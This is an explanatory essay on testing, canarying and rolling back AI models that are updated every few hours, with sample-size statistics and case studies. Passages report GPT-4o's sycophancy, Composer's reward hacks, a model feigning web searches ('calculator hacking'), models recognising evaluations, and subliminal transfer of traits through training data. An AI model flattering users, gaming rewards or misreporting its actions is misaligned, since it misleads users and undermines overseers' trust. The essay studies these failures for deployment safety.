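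A trial has to run the old and new versions at the same time. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI (2026), tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour in ChatGPT and found that a typical rate varied more during the life of one model than between that model and the next. Changes to system prompts may explain part of this, but a developer who compared this week's complaints with last week's could still easily blame the wrong cause.

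Canaries are useful for ordinary software. Waze, the navigation app, estimates that they can prevent a quarter of all incidents on its services, including most of those that affect users (Davidovich and Chamley, *Canary analysis*).

### A staged rollout and who can stop it

Uber's *Raising the Bar on ML Model Deployment Safety* describes a system in use in 2025. Uber runs thousands of machine-learning models and retrains many daily or weekly. A new version first makes predictions on historical data. In most critical uses, it then runs as a shadow, processing the same live inputs as the current model while software logs both sets of outputs. If it passes, it serves a small share of traffic. The platform monitors error rates, latency and processor use, and automatically returns traffic to the last good version if any of them crosses its threshold. These protections apply to every model by default,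 and the team that owns a model can add its own.

Uber reports that it now detects regressions within hours, where they once persisted for days. But its automatic stop conditions would not have caught the sycophantic GPT-4o, because flattering answers presumably arrived as quickly and reliably as any others. Uber expects agents to need additional metrics, such as policy compliance and hallucination rate.

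A rollout plan for a coding agent might look like this. The shares of users after the canary follow Spotify's stages, and the stop conditions are hypothetical.

| Stage | Share of users | Stop if | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow | 0% | Invalid tool calls are 50% more common than with the incumbent | Release software |
| Canary | 1% | Errors double, or the agent deletes files without permission | Release software, or the engineer on duty |
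| Expansion | 10% | The data fail to rule out a 0.3-point rise in dissatisfied follow-ups | Release software, or the product's owner |
| Wide release | 50% | Reviewers find a new kind of harmful answer | Any safety reviewer |
| Full release | 100% | Any earlier condition occurs | Any of the above |

A safety reviewer should be able to stop the rollout without the product team's agreement, since a mistaken stop does little harm when updates are frequent. For software releases, Google's *Canarying Releases* lists as requirements a way to deploy a change to a subset of the service, a way to judge whether the change is good, and a release process that includes that judgement. OpenAI had the first two in April 2025, but it launched the update despite its testers' doubts.

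### How many interactions a small change takes

Cursor reported a 3.13% fall in dissatisfied follow-up messages. Suppose such messages originally followed 10% of interactions. A relative fall of 3.13% is then an absolute fall of $\delta = 0.00313$, or about a third of a percentage point. The number of interactions needed in each arm (each of the two groups being compared) is roughly

$$n \approx \frac{16\,p(1-p)}{\delta^2} = \frac{16 \times 0.1 \times 0.9}{0.00313^2} \approx 147{,}000.$$

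The factor of 16 is $2(1.96+0.84)^2$ rounded up, and it gives an 80% chance of detecting the change at the 5% significance level. By the same formula, 3,000 interactions per arm are enough to detect a rise in crashes from 0.1% to 0.5%.

With a 1% canary, the product must handle 14.7 million interactions before the canary collects 147,000. Comparing the canary with all other users roughly halves the number required, because their average has almost no sampling error. The size of the change affects that number far more. If Cursor's improvement built up over ten equal updates, detecting any one of them would take 100 times as many interactions, or about 15 million per arm.

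The formula also assumes that interactions are independent, but one user's interactions tend to resemble each other. If each user contributes 20 interactions with a correlation of 0.1, the variance is $1 + 19 \times 0.1 = 2.9$ times as large, and the test needs about 426,000 interactions instead of 147,000. In an earlier system that Uber built for staged rollouts, a test that treated sessions as independent raised false alarms just over 30% of the time. Allowing for the correlation reduced this to 5%.

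A developer can recover some precision by adjusting for what it already knows about each user or device, such as how slow the connection usually is. If this information explains half the variance, the trial needs half as much data. *Anytime-Valid Linear Models and Regression Adjusted Causal Inference in Randomized Experiments* (2022) applies such an adjustment to a canary test for a video streaming service and reports that it clearly shortened the test.

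### Harms too rare to appear

For serious harm, the developer usually wants to know how common it could be if the trial found none. If the true rate is $p$, the chance of seeing no cases in $n$ independent responses is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives

$$p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

If a developer checks 10,000 responses and finds none harmful, the rule of three lets them be 95% confident only that the rate of harmful responses is below 3 in 10,000. A service with 100 million responses a day could still produce up to 30,000 harmful ones daily. Ruling out a rate above one in a million with the same confidence takes three million checked responses, none of them harmful.

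A harmful response counts only if a person or a grader recognises it. If a grader catches half of all cases, the developer needs six million responses instead of three million, and if it can't recognise the fault at all, no sample is large enough. In *Zero Hallucination, by Construction*, Răduță, Velicu and colleagues (2026) warn that a language model used as a grader may share the blind spots of the model it grades. A grader that wrongly flags one safe response in 1,000 would also give reviewers 3,000 false alarms to read in a sample of three million.

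Developers can fail to recognize a fault even when it is common enough for users to complain. Willison (September 2025) quotes Anthropic's explanation of three bugs in the systems that serve Claude. Anthropic's evaluations missed the degradation users were reporting, and its privacy practices made the bugs harder to investigate.

A developer can save effort by checking the responses most likely to be harmful. OpenAI describes a method called LASER, which uses simple classifiers and reasoning models to choose which data to evaluate. This should find more faults per response checked, but the rule of three does not apply directly because it assumes a random sample. The developer has to correct for the selection before estimating the fault rate.

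### Why checking early causes false alarms

Developers running a canary want to check the results constantly, to stop a bad candidate before it harms more people. But an ordinary significance test has a 5% false alarm rate only if they check once, at a sample size fixed beforehand. The measured difference fluctuates randomly as data arrive, so each extra check gives it another chance to cross the threshold. Five evenly spaced checks raise the false alarm rate to about 14%.

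Lindon and colleagues had seen developers at Netflix check results repeatedly during a trial, and simulated the extreme case, in which the developer tests after every new pair of observations. They compared two identical versions 100 times, continuing each run until each version had 5,000 observations. One standard test raised false alarms in 64 of the 100 runs, and another in 57. A sequential test, which stays valid however often the developer checks the results, raised none.

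A sequential test works by using a wider margin of error. One method divides the permitted error $\alpha$ among all possible sample sizes, in shares proportional to $1/n^2$, much as Lonkar's rule divides its budget among an endless series of candidates. For the share of observations below any given value, the margin is then

$$\epsilon_n = \sqrt{\frac{1}{2n}\ln\frac{\pi^2 n^2}{3\alpha}}.$$

Netflix uses a tighter formula. With 10,000 observations and $\alpha = 0.05$, its margin is about 2.8 percentage points, compared with 1.4 if the results are checked only once. Being able to check at any time therefore requires about four times as much data for the same precision, at least with this general method.

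Netflix's test compares the whole distribution of a measurement instead of just its average. If a few viewers wait much longer for a film to start while others wait slightly less, the average may not change. The test raises an alarm as soon as its confidence band for the difference excludes zero at any point. It accepts the new version once the entire band fits within a tolerance chosen by the developer.

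In one canary, this method detected slower starts after about 65 seconds. The median delay had risen by somewhere between 11 and 255 milliseconds. In another, it took 11 seconds to detect a bug that stopped some devices from playing anything. Lindon and colleagues estimate that the company's older tests would have taken at least 30 minutes.

These results are impressive, but the conditions were close to ideal. The faults acted immediately, and software could record every failed start without having to judge quality. Sequential testing also saves the most time when the candidate is bad. By Netflix's formula, confirming that two versions differ by less than one percentage point across the whole distribution could take about 1.3 million observations per arm. An hour of canary testing without an alarm therefore rules out a severe fault, but not necessarily a small decline in performance.

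### What a canary misses

Some harm, such as a security hole in code that users accepted, takes longer to appear than any canary trial lasts. To detect it, a developer can keep a small group of users on an older checkpoint for months and compare them with everyone else. By then everyone else will have used hundreds of checkpoints, so the comparison can show that the updates together caused harm, but not which update was responsible.

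A canary must be larger to detect harm that is concentrated in a small group of users. If one conversation in 300 shows signs of severe vulnerability, as in the Claude sample, a canary of 10,000 conversations would contain only about 33 of them. If an update doubled the share of these conversations that go badly, from 10% to 20%, detecting the change would take about 200 of them per arm, and therefore a canary of about 60,000 conversations. The developer would also have to identify the vulnerable conversations and analyse them separately.

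A larger sample doesn't help detect faults that users like. Ten times as many ratings would only have made OpenAI more confident in GPT-4o. The trial has to include a measure that doesn't depend on users' approval, such as independent grading of the answers the canary group received.

### Choosing who goes first

According to New Relic, Google engineer Štěpán Davidovič describes trade-offs in choosing the size of a canary (a trial release to a small share of users), its length and the number of measurements. A larger group represents users better but exposes more of them to a bad release. A longer trial gives better data but delays the update. Taking more measurements can catch more faults but also adds noise and false signals.

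A random sample is the obvious choice, and sampling users is usually better than sampling single requests, because an agent that changes versions halfway through a task is hard to evaluate. Within a company, sampling whole teams may be better still. If one programmer's agent adds faulty code to a shared project, colleagues in the comparison group will also run into it, and the difference between the two versions will look smaller than it is.

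A developer that updates often also has to decide whether to test each update on the same users. Drawing a new random 1% for each of 144 updates a month would put 76% of users in at least one canary that month ($1 - 0.99^{144}$). Using a fixed 1% would keep everyone else out of the canaries, but the same people would receive every bad candidate. Rotating the group seems fairer, although it makes delayed harm harder to trace.

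The ethical case for a canary is strong when the alternative is to release the update to everyone at once, because somebody has to use a new model first and a canary exposes far fewer people. The case is weaker when the developer already suspects a serious fault, because a few users bear the risk while everyone else benefits from what the developer learns. Unlike patients in a drug trial, who give informed consent, users in a canary often don't know they are in one.

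Using volunteers, as in the "alpha" phase that OpenAI promised, solves much of the consent problem. But volunteers are probably more experienced than the average user and more alert to faults, so they may cope well with a model that would harm others. A reasonable compromise is to start with volunteers and move to a random sample once the remaining risks are small and reversible.

Dmytro Dzhulgakov of Fireworks, which provides infrastructure for training Composer, argues in the Sequoia Capital interview that training on real users requires a much higher minimum standard, because the developer is effectively running A/B tests on them. A failed live session gives someone a bad experience, while a failed simulation only wastes some computing time. By this argument, developers should not rely on the canary to detect severe harm, because a live trial can reveal such harm only once it has happened.

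### Keeping the candidate frozen

If the developer changes the candidate halfway through a trial, the result is an average over two models and may describe neither. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* does not treat a sample as fresh evidence for a new version if the developer used its result to make that version. A developer who finds a fault at the 10% stage and trains it away has therefore created a new candidate, which should go back to the start. The prompt and tools also have to stay fixed, because a change to either could cause the difference the trial measures.

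The incumbent should also stay fixed during the trial, which is difficult when updates ship often. A developer who ships every five hours would replace the incumbent about 14 times in a three-day trial. The trial would then provide little evidence about whether the candidate is better than the model now serving users.

In a live training loop like Cursor's, trial users also supply training data. If the developer trains a candidate partly on feedback from one canary group and then tests it on the same people, it may do unusually well because it has learned from their projects and habits. The trial would then overstate how much the candidate helps everyone else. The simplest remedy is to set aside users whose interactions never enter training and draw the trial groups from them.

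That remedy slows the loop. Five hours at 1% of traffic yields only as much on-policy data as three minutes at full traffic. If those data come from users set aside for testing, the loop can't use them. A developer who wants fast training therefore has a strong incentive to widen the release quickly, before the trial has produced much evidence.

### Replaying old conversations

A developer can learn some of what a live trial would show by running the candidate on past conversations with users. In the OpenAI study, Williams and colleagues took conversations with an earlier model, cut each one off after a randomly chosen user message and had the candidate write the next reply. Graders then measured how often the replies contained each of 20 kinds of misbehaviour. The researchers used these rates as forecasts and checked them after release by running the same graders on real traffic. The study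 covered about 1.3 million conversations from four GPT-5-series models, all from users who allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve models.

When the rate of a misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5, replay predicted the direction correctly in 84% of cases. For the kinds of misbehaviour that OpenAI's usual tests also covered, replay was right 92% of the time and those tests were right 54% of the time. The usual tests reuse prompts that caused trouble before, so they are less informative about ordinary use. Models also recognise them easily. A detector based on GPT-5.2 identified at least 98.9% of the records from the usual tests as evaluations, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and a similar share of replayed ones.

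Predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, but this mostly reflects the large differences between common and rare misbehaviours. For GPT-5.4, the forecasts were no more accurate overall than assuming that every rate would stay the same, though they did better for rates that changed substantially. A five-hour update will normally change most rates very little, so replay would mainly be useful for flagging the occasional large jump.

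The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. Replay predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times higher. A mismatch between the test system and the live one seems to have caused the error. The researchers estimate that if the two had matched perfectly, their largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

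Such a match is difficult for agents, because their behaviour depends on files and services that may have changed since the original conversation. Williams and colleagues used another model to simulate the tools, and gave it the original record, the code as it stood at the time, examples of past tool responses and read-only access to network services. When a model was asked to pick the real session from a pair, it chose the simulated one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Without these aids, it chose the simulated one only 11.6% of the time.

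Replay can't detect behaviour that doesn't occur in the sample. The researchers set their threshold for detecting a new misbehaviour at about 0.003%, the rate the rule of three gives for 100,000 responses. They note that a catastrophic failure occurring once in 10 million conversations would probably not appear in a replay of one million.

### Simulating the customer

Replay stops after one reply, so it misses how the user reacts. *Screen Before You Serve* (Alcobaça, Rossell and colleagues, 2026) describes how Nubank, a Brazilian digital bank, simulates whole conversations with its customer service agent. One model plays the customer, and simulated tools return made-up records. The developer runs the incumbent and the candidate through the same mix of situations. A candidate that meets a standard set in advance becomes eligible for a live A/B test. A batch of 100 conversations takes less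 than ten minutes, which would fit into a five-hour cycle.

Across four earlier versions of the agent, failure rates in simulation and in real use had a correlation of 0.74. Simulation ranked the best and worst versions correctly but swapped the middle two. With only four versions, a correlation this high would often arise by chance. The simulated customers also talked much more than real ones. Only 22% used 50 words or fewer in a conversation, compared with 89% of real customers.

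The live results are more convincing. After more than 16,000 simulated conversations with various models and settings, Nubank chose a new underlying model for the agent and improved its prompt. In the A/B test, the share of customers who solved their problem without asking for a person rose by 8.8 percentage points. A satisfaction score fell by 1.2 points, with a 95% interval from −4.0 to +1.6. Because that interval includes drops of up to 4 points, the new model would fail a non-inferiority test with a three-point margin. The data therefore don't quite support Alcobaça and colleagues' conclusion that the new model matched the old one on satisfaction.

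Simulation also caught broken tool calls before they reached any customers. It could not test the bank's real systems, including their speed and any lasting effects of an action, so Nubank still relies on live trials to confirm an improvement.

### Forecasting rare behaviour from small samples

Counting only failures discards information when almost every response is safe, because a prompt that gets a refusal once may still have a one-in-1,000 chance of getting a harmful answer. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) estimates this chance for each test prompt and uses the highest estimates to predict the risk from a much larger set of prompts.

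Let $Q(n)$ be the probability of a harmful answer that only one prompt in $n$ reaches or exceeds. The researchers found that, for large $n$, it roughly follows

$$-\ln Q(n) = C\,n^{-k},$$

where $C$ and $k$ are constants that they estimate from the ten most dangerous prompts in the test. Suppose the worst prompt in 100 succeeds 0.1% of the time and the worst in 1,000 succeeds 1% of the time. The value of $-\ln Q$ has then fallen from 6.9 to 4.6, or by a third. If it falls by another third with each tenfold increase, the worst prompt in 10,000 will succeed about 4.6% of the time and the worst in 100,000 about 13% of the time. A developer who had tested only 1,000 prompts, and seen hardly any failures, would know to expect a serious one after release.

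The researchers tried this on Claude models from 2024, with prompts that another model had written to extract instructions for making dangerous substances. They used 900 prompts to forecast the highest risk among 90,000, and 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all their settings, 72% of forecasts were that close, and the method underestimated the risk about a third of the time.

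A forecast that can be off by up to ten times is too imprecise to show whether a candidate is slightly less safe than the incumbent. It may still be accurate enough to warn, without exposing any users, that a fault nobody has seen yet will probably appear among millions of them. The forecast also assumes that users will send the same kinds of prompts as the test contains. Jones and colleagues suggest that data from a small beta test could help with this, but such data would not cover uses that develop later.

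## What does a rollback restore, and what does it leave behind?

When a fault gets past every test and forecast, the developer can return traffic to an earlier checkpoint. A rollback restores the model's earlier behaviour, but it doesn't undo the edits the faulty checkpoint made, the advice it gave or the training data it produced. If the model keeps learning during deployment, it can relearn the fault from that data after the rollback.

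### Keeping an old version ready

A developer can roll back to a checkpoint only if nobody has overwritten it. *A Framework for Rapidly Developing and Deploying Protection* (Swanda, Chang et al., 2025) describes how Cisco preserves earlier versions of its guardrails, the detectors that screen a language model's inputs and outputs for attacks. Cisco never alters a released version, and it runs each new version alongside the old one. Routing software sends a customer's requests to one of the versions, so rolling back only requires changing the route.

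With a large chat model, changing the route is still easy, but the servers behind it need the old weights in memory. OpenAI took about 24 hours to return GPT-4o to its previous version, and said it needed the time to keep the service stable and avoid new problems. Suppose a new model occupies every server, and the developer can take 5% of them out of service at a time. If each batch needs an hour to finish its open requests, load the old weights and pass a check, the full rollback takes 20 hours. The old model also has to reprocess every continuing conversation, because it can't reuse the intermediate results that the new one stored.

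A second full set of servers would cut the switching time to minutes but double the hardware. Rollback is much easier during a staged rollout, because the incumbent still runs on most servers. This is a good reason to keep the incumbent running at reduced capacity for a few days after a full release.

Some updates are easier to remove because they sit in an adapter, a small set of weights added to a frozen model. The most common kind, LoRA (low-rank adaptation), replaces a weight matrix $W$ with

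$$W + BA,$$

where $B$ and $A$ are long, thin matrices. If $W$ has 8,000 rows and columns and the adapter has rank 16, $B$ and $A$ together hold 256,000 numbers, or 0.4% of the 64 million in $W$. Detaching the adapter restores $W$ exactly, provided the developer kept it separate. This wouldn't work for Composer as Cursor described it, because each update adjusts all the weights. Cursor would need a full copy of every checkpoint it might want back.

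The previous checkpoint may not be safe either. If users take three days to expose a fault, a loop that ships a checkpoint every five hours will have shipped about 14 by then, each trained from the one before. As long as the fault persists once it appears, the developer can find where it began by testing the middle checkpoint, keeping the half of the range where the fault first appears, and repeating. Eight tests are enough to search a month's 144 checkpoints. A fault that grew gradually, like Composer's habit of asking questions, has no clear starting point, so the developer has to decide how much of it is acceptable.

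Resuming training takes more than the old weights. Adam, a widely used training algorithm, moves the weights along a running average of recent gradients, the adjustments that each batch of data calls for:

$$m_t = 0.9\,m_{t-1} + 0.1\,g_t.$$

If the developer restores the weights but keeps the current average $m$, the average will keep pushing the weights towards the fault. Its remaining influence adds up to $0.9 + 0.9^2 + 0.9^3 + \dots = 9$, or roughly nine more steps in the wrong direction. The developer should therefore save the training algorithm's state and the version of the reward code with each checkpoint.

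The software around the model may have changed too. An old checkpoint could call a tool that has since been renamed, or fail to read a new memory format. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* suggests saving a recovery package with the tool versions, feature settings, routing state and any steps needed to convert stored data. It also recommends testing the recovery in advance, which seems especially worthwhile when a rollback may happen at night or over a weekend.

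### Temporary fixes

A new system prompt can reach users long before the old weights do. In GPT-4o's case, the prompt that OpenAI replaced was part of the problem. Willison's (2025) comparison of the two versions shows that the earlier one told the model to adapt to the user's tone and preferences over the course of a conversation. OpenAI's Aidan McLaughlin acknowledged that it had unintended effects. Removing a harmful instruction probably works better than adding one to suppress something the weights have learned.

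Simple rules outside the model are another quick measure. When Cisco learns of a new attack, it writes a text-matching rule, checks it against stored prompts and releases it while the slower detector update goes through days or weeks of validation. Swanda and colleagues prefer rules for urgent fixes because a rule's effects are easier to predict than a retrained model's. For a coding agent, the equivalent would be to block a dangerous command in the software that runs the agent. Such rules protect users regardless of the weights, but only against behaviour that a rule can detect, and no text-matching rule could have reliably detected sycophancy.

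### What the old weights can't undo

The most serious things a rollback leaves behind are the effects of actions in the outside world. If an agent has deleted a file, the developer may be able to restore it from a backup, but nobody can recall an email or a leaked password. Lonkar recommends identifying such actions before a candidate goes live and controlling them more strictly. An agent that can change records may need human approval for each action, even in a small canary. Code with a security hole also stays in users' projects after the rollback, and the developer can warn the affected users only if its logs record which checkpoint made each edit.

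Stored text can also carry the fault past a rollback. When a user resumes an old conversation, the restored model reads the faulty model's replies and may imitate them. Memory files also survive, and OpenAI found that users' memories sometimes made GPT-4o's sycophancy worse, although it had no evidence that they did so in general. The developer could restore an earlier copy of each memory file, but that would erase facts that users had since asked the assistant to remember.

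A rollback also discards useful updates. If only one of the 14 updates was harmful, returning to the checkpoint before it may remove up to 13 improvements. The loop can't simply relearn them from stored data, because those data are off-policy for the restored checkpoint. Collecting new data and training again would take about 70 hours at the original pace.

A developer can easily overlook customised models during a rollback. If it customised a model for one company from a faulty checkpoint, that model keeps the fault after everyone else returns to an older version. If the customisation is an adapter, the developer can attach it to the restored weights, but the adapter was trained on the faulty weights and nobody has tested it with the restored ones. The developer needs to record which checkpoints each version was built from, and every affected version has to pass the gate again.

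Finally, users may have come to rely on the withdrawn version. Some will have adjusted their prompts to it or written programs that expect its output format, and a rollback is another change that could break them. Others may already have acted on its advice. OpenAI concluded from the GPT-4o episode that many people used ChatGPT for deeply personal advice. These users won't learn from a rollback alone that the advice they received was unreliable.

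### The contaminated training queue

After a rollback in a live loop, the training queue still holds conversations with the faulty checkpoint. Many may have high rewards, since some faults spread because users like them. Training the restored model on these conversations could bring the fault back. Even conversations with accurate rewards are off-policy for the restored model.

Research on subliminal learning gives developers a reason not to keep the remaining conversations after filtering out the visibly bad ones. In a typical experiment, researchers tell a model to love cats and have it continue sequences of numbers. They then train another copy of the model on those numbers, and it sometimes names cats as its favourite animal, even though the training data contain no mention of cats. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) notes that this happens most consistently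 when both models derive from the same original, as a faulty checkpoint and its predecessor do. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) warns that harmless-looking data could pass on unintended behaviour that inspecting the data's meaning would not reveal.

It is unclear how far this applies to a live loop. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes the effect to LoRA training. If so, the risk may be lower in a loop that updates all the weights. The paper also reports that the effect appears reliably in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, but OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service trains those models. In addition, the usual experiments train a model to imitate text, whereas reinforcement learning makes some outputs less likely.

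Discarding data by origin still seems the better policy, because the developer only has to label each record with the checkpoint that produced it and loses only the data from the faulty period. Most of that data is off-policy for the restored model anyway. The developer should keep a copy of the discarded data outside the training system, since the faulty conversations are the best evidence of what went wrong.

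### When the cause stays in training

Restoring a clean checkpoint and emptying the queue are not enough to prevent a fault from returning if the reward still favours it. If Cursor had restored an older Composer but continued to discard broken tool calls, further training would have encouraged the model to produce them again.

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a fault that returned. After the launch of GPT-5.1, ChatGPT's use of the word "goblin" rose by 175%, and GPT-5.4 used it even more. OpenAI traced this to an optional "Nerdy" personality, which produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the uses of the word, about 78 times as many per response as the rest of ChatGPT. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI checked, the reward for this personality gave higher scores to answers that mentioned goblins or gremlins.

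OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality in March 2026, and goblins became less common in GPT-5.4's answers. But the habit had already spread to responses without the Nerdy prompt, and some of the model's outputs had gone into later training data. GPT-5.5 began training before OpenAI found the cause. It never offered the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4.

For later training, OpenAI removed the reward and filtered out data that contained the creature words. As a stopgap, it added an instruction to GPT-5.5's prompt in Codex, its coding product, to suppress the habit. It also published a command that removes the instruction for users who want the goblin references. The habit can return because the instruction did not change the weights.

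The filter also shows the limits of selecting data by content. OpenAI had to discover that mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons were part of the same habit, while most mentions of frogs were legitimate. If a reward favoured a subtler fault, such as overconfidence, there would be no convenient list of words to filter by.

### An experiment with automatic rollback

*Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (Sadeghian, Shafaei and colleagues, 2026) tested how software might choose between these responses. Their system, RAR, manages a model that makes simple predictions from a stream of data, such as whether a flight will be late. The model becomes outdated as the data change, and each correct answer arrives 800 cases after the prediction.

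RAR retrains only if a detector reports a change, at least 70% of the answers in the training window have arrived, and accuracy has dropped by at least five percentage points. If it detects a change but either other condition fails, it alerts a person and keeps the current model. Otherwise, it moves through the states below.

| State | What the system does | When it moves on |
|---|---|---|
| Serving | Uses the current model and watches for changes | When it retrains |
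| First canary | Sends 20% of cases to the new model | After 300 of these cases have answers |
| Second canary | Sends every case to the new model and scores the old one in the background | After 600 cases have answers |
| Soft hold, after a rollback for poor quality | Blocks retraining | After 1,500 cases, or earlier if accuracy collapses while the data are clean |
| Hard hold, after a rollback for corrupted data | Blocks retraining without exception | After 5,000 cases, or 200 clean checks in a row |

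A new model fails the canary if its accuracy is more than three points below the old model's, if it does worse than always guessing the most common answer, or if the incoming data look corrupted. To replace the old model, it must also win enough of the cases on which exactly one of the two is right. With $a$ wins and $b$ losses, the rule is

$$\frac{a-b}{\sqrt{a+b}} \ge 1.$$

For instance, 34 wins and 26 losses give 1.03, which just passes. This is a weak standard, because an equally good model would pass about 16% of the time.

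The system has two holds because corrupted data and ordinary bad updates need different remedies. Retraining on corrupted data can only do harm, so the system waits for clean data. After an ordinary bad update, a long wait could leave users with an outdated model just when the data have changed.

The researchers ran RAR on 13 streams. Eight were real, covering subjects such as electricity prices, weather, flights and insect sensors, and five were real streams with added changes or faults. They compared it with six simpler policies: never responding, retraining on a schedule, retraining whenever the detector reports a change, alerting only, adding just the canary and rollback to detector-triggered retraining, and retraining only when the expected benefit exceeds the cost. Each policy's score was

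$$U = \text{correct predictions} - \rho\,(N_r + 0.05N_a + 0.2N_b),$$

where $N_r$, $N_a$ and $N_b$ count retrainings, alerts and rollbacks, and $\rho$ is the cost of one retraining, measured in wrong predictions.

The results were mostly negative for RAR. With $\rho = 1$, when a retraining counts against the score no more than one wrong prediction does, removing the canary raised the score on 11 of the 13 streams, lowered it on one and made no difference on the other. Adding a canary to the detector-triggered policy lowered the score on 11 streams. RAR also did badly on the stream meant to show the value of rollback, which had corrupted data that RAR's filter couldn't detect. It rolled back there, but still scored about 25,800 points less than retraining at every detected change, a gap equal to nearly 5% of the number of predictions.

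The canary did badly because it rejected many retrained models that would have helped. On the forest-cover stream, a model that never changed was right about 41% of the time, compared with 69% for detector-triggered retraining, so almost any new model would have been an improvement. A chat model usually loses far less when its developer keeps last week's version, so wrongly blocking an update does less harm than it did in this study.

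RAR did better when the penalty for retraining was high. On four streams, it beat the three main alternatives (no response, scheduled retraining and detector-triggered retraining) over some range of penalties, though the lowest of these ranges began at about 41 wrong predictions per retraining. The separate holds made no measurable difference in the planned test. The researchers then built a stream in which a real change followed soon after corrupted data. A single long hold blocked retraining through the change in all 30 runs, while RAR resumed in time and averaged 67.0% accuracy instead of 62.5%. This result shows that separate holds can help, but it doesn't measure how often they would.

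RAR rolls back updates only during a canary, so the study doesn't test reversing a full release, as OpenAI had to do with GPT-4o. It also used simple predictors instead of language models, and counted every error equally. On the forest-cover stream, the canary led to about 14,200 more errors. If all errors are equally harmful, it did more harm than good, but it would be worthwhile if it stopped a single release that would do more harm than 14,200 ordinary errors. Sadeghian and colleagues acknowledge that their rankings could change if some errors counted more than others.

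### Stopping an update before or after release

Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) compared a gate with rollback more directly in *Evolving Skill Modules under a Fixed Planner*. They trained neural networks to control two simulated robot arms that put a peg in a hole. Training produced a new candidate in each of 13 rounds, and in three of those rounds the researchers damaged the candidate by adding random noise to its weights. Four runs with different random seeds produced 12 damaged candidates, which earned between 16.0% and 36.4% less reward than the versions they would replace.

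One policy released every candidate. The gate policy ran the candidate and the current version on 30 fresh attempts each and rejected the candidate if its average reward was more than 10% below the current version's. The rollback policy also released every candidate, but restored the previous version if the reward fell more than 15% below the median of the last three rounds.

| Policy | Damaged candidates caught | Average drop in reward at release | Average recovery time |
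|---|---|---|---|
| No gate | – | 14.5% | 0.9 rounds, with one case that never recovered |
| Gate | 12 of 12, before release | None | – |
| Rollback | 9 of 12, after release | 17.6% | 0.9 rounds |

The gate rejected every candidate that Qin and colleagues damaged, but they warn that this result was nearly guaranteed because they added enough noise to push the losses well above the 10% limit. A gate could catch every fault of that size and still miss most of the small losses typical of a five-hour update. The gate also rejected 22.5% of the candidates they had not damaged, ranging from none with two of the seeds to half with another. Some of those candidates may really have been worse, so 22.5% isn't a false alarm rate.

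All three of the rollback policy's misses came from the same seed, where the measured drops stayed within the 15% limit. In a separate test with weaker noise, the losses were smaller and the rule never triggered, as expected from its threshold. The rule can also miss a gradual decline because it compares each score with the median of the last three rounds. If every update loses 5%, that median is always the score from two rounds earlier, so the apparent drop is only $1 - 0.95^2 = 9.75\%$. The rule would never trigger, even after ten updates had removed 40% of the reward. A rollback trigger therefore needs a fixed reference version, as a gate does.

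Here too, a rollback restored the weights but didn't rebuild the learning software's separate record of each skill's best past reward. The software could therefore keep comparing new versions with a version that was no longer in use.

### Who should decide, and when to fix forward

Automatic triggers work best for faults that software can count, such as crashes and invalid tool calls. A trigger based on thumbs-up ratings would have left the sycophantic GPT-4o update in place.

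A badly chosen trigger can also reverse good updates. Sadeghian and colleagues point out that after a sharp change in the data, a correct new model will disagree with an outdated one almost every time, so a rule that rolls back whenever the two disagree would remove the correct model. Their system treats disagreement as a fault only if the new model gives everyone the same answer while the old model's answers still vary.

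They also warn that an automatic rollback can silently restore a model whose known faults were the reason for retraining. Suppose an update closes a security hole but slows responses, and a trigger on response time reverses it. The hole is then open again, possibly without anyone noticing. A sensible policy would let software stop most updates immediately, but require a person to approve the reversal of a safety fix and the restart of training after any rollback. A mistaken stop does little harm, whereas restarting training before the cause is fixed can bring the whole problem back.

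A quick corrective update is the alternative to rollback, and it keeps the useful changes from training. Cursor dealt with both of Composer's reward hacks this way, and Jackson and colleagues mention no return to an earlier checkpoint. In the robot experiment, further training usually repaired the damage about as quickly as rollback did. But that damage was random noise, which ordinary training tends to correct. With a flawed reward, further training would have added to the damage until someone found the flaw.

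Further training is also less able to correct a fault once the fault has become severe. Reinforcement learning can reward only what the model still does, so if Composer made an edit in only one reply out of 1,000, the corrected reward would have few edits to reinforce. An older checkpoint that still edits normally would then be a better place to start retraining.

A corrective update is often better than a rollback when the fault is mild and its cause is known. If the fault is serious or unexplained, the developer should roll back first and work on the correction afterwards, because a corrective update is a new candidate that could introduce new faults, and its weights take as long to load onto the servers as the old ones.

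## Can testing keep pace with updates every few hours?

Testing can keep pace with updates every five hours when software can detect the fault within an hour or two, as when a model stops refusing requests it should refuse or makes broken tool calls. Other faults take people days to notice, which is too slow for this schedule, and extra hardware doesn't make users or experts react sooner. A developer who updates every few hours must therefore either release most checkpoints before the slower tests finish or release fewer checkpoints.

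### The time budget

Cursor doesn't publish how much of its five-hour cycle it spends on testing, but users alone can take up to an hour to react to an edit, so testing probably takes an hour or two.

Safety tests of major new models take far longer than the five-hour cycle. miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* collects the published figures for outside evaluations. The UK's AI Security Institute had three working days with Claude Opus 4.6, and METR, an independent evaluator, spent three weeks on GPT-5. The table compares such times with the five-hour cycle.

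| Test or event | Time | Five-hour cycles |
|---|---|---|
| Automated test suite | Minutes to hours | One or less, for short tasks |
| Anthropic's internal review of an early Claude Mythos Preview | 24 hours | 5 |
| Recognition of GPT-4o's sycophancy, counted from the end of the rollout | 2 days | 10 |
| Canary or A/B test for a small change | 3 days or more | 14 or more |
| Outside evaluation | 3 working days to 3 weeks | 14 to 100 |
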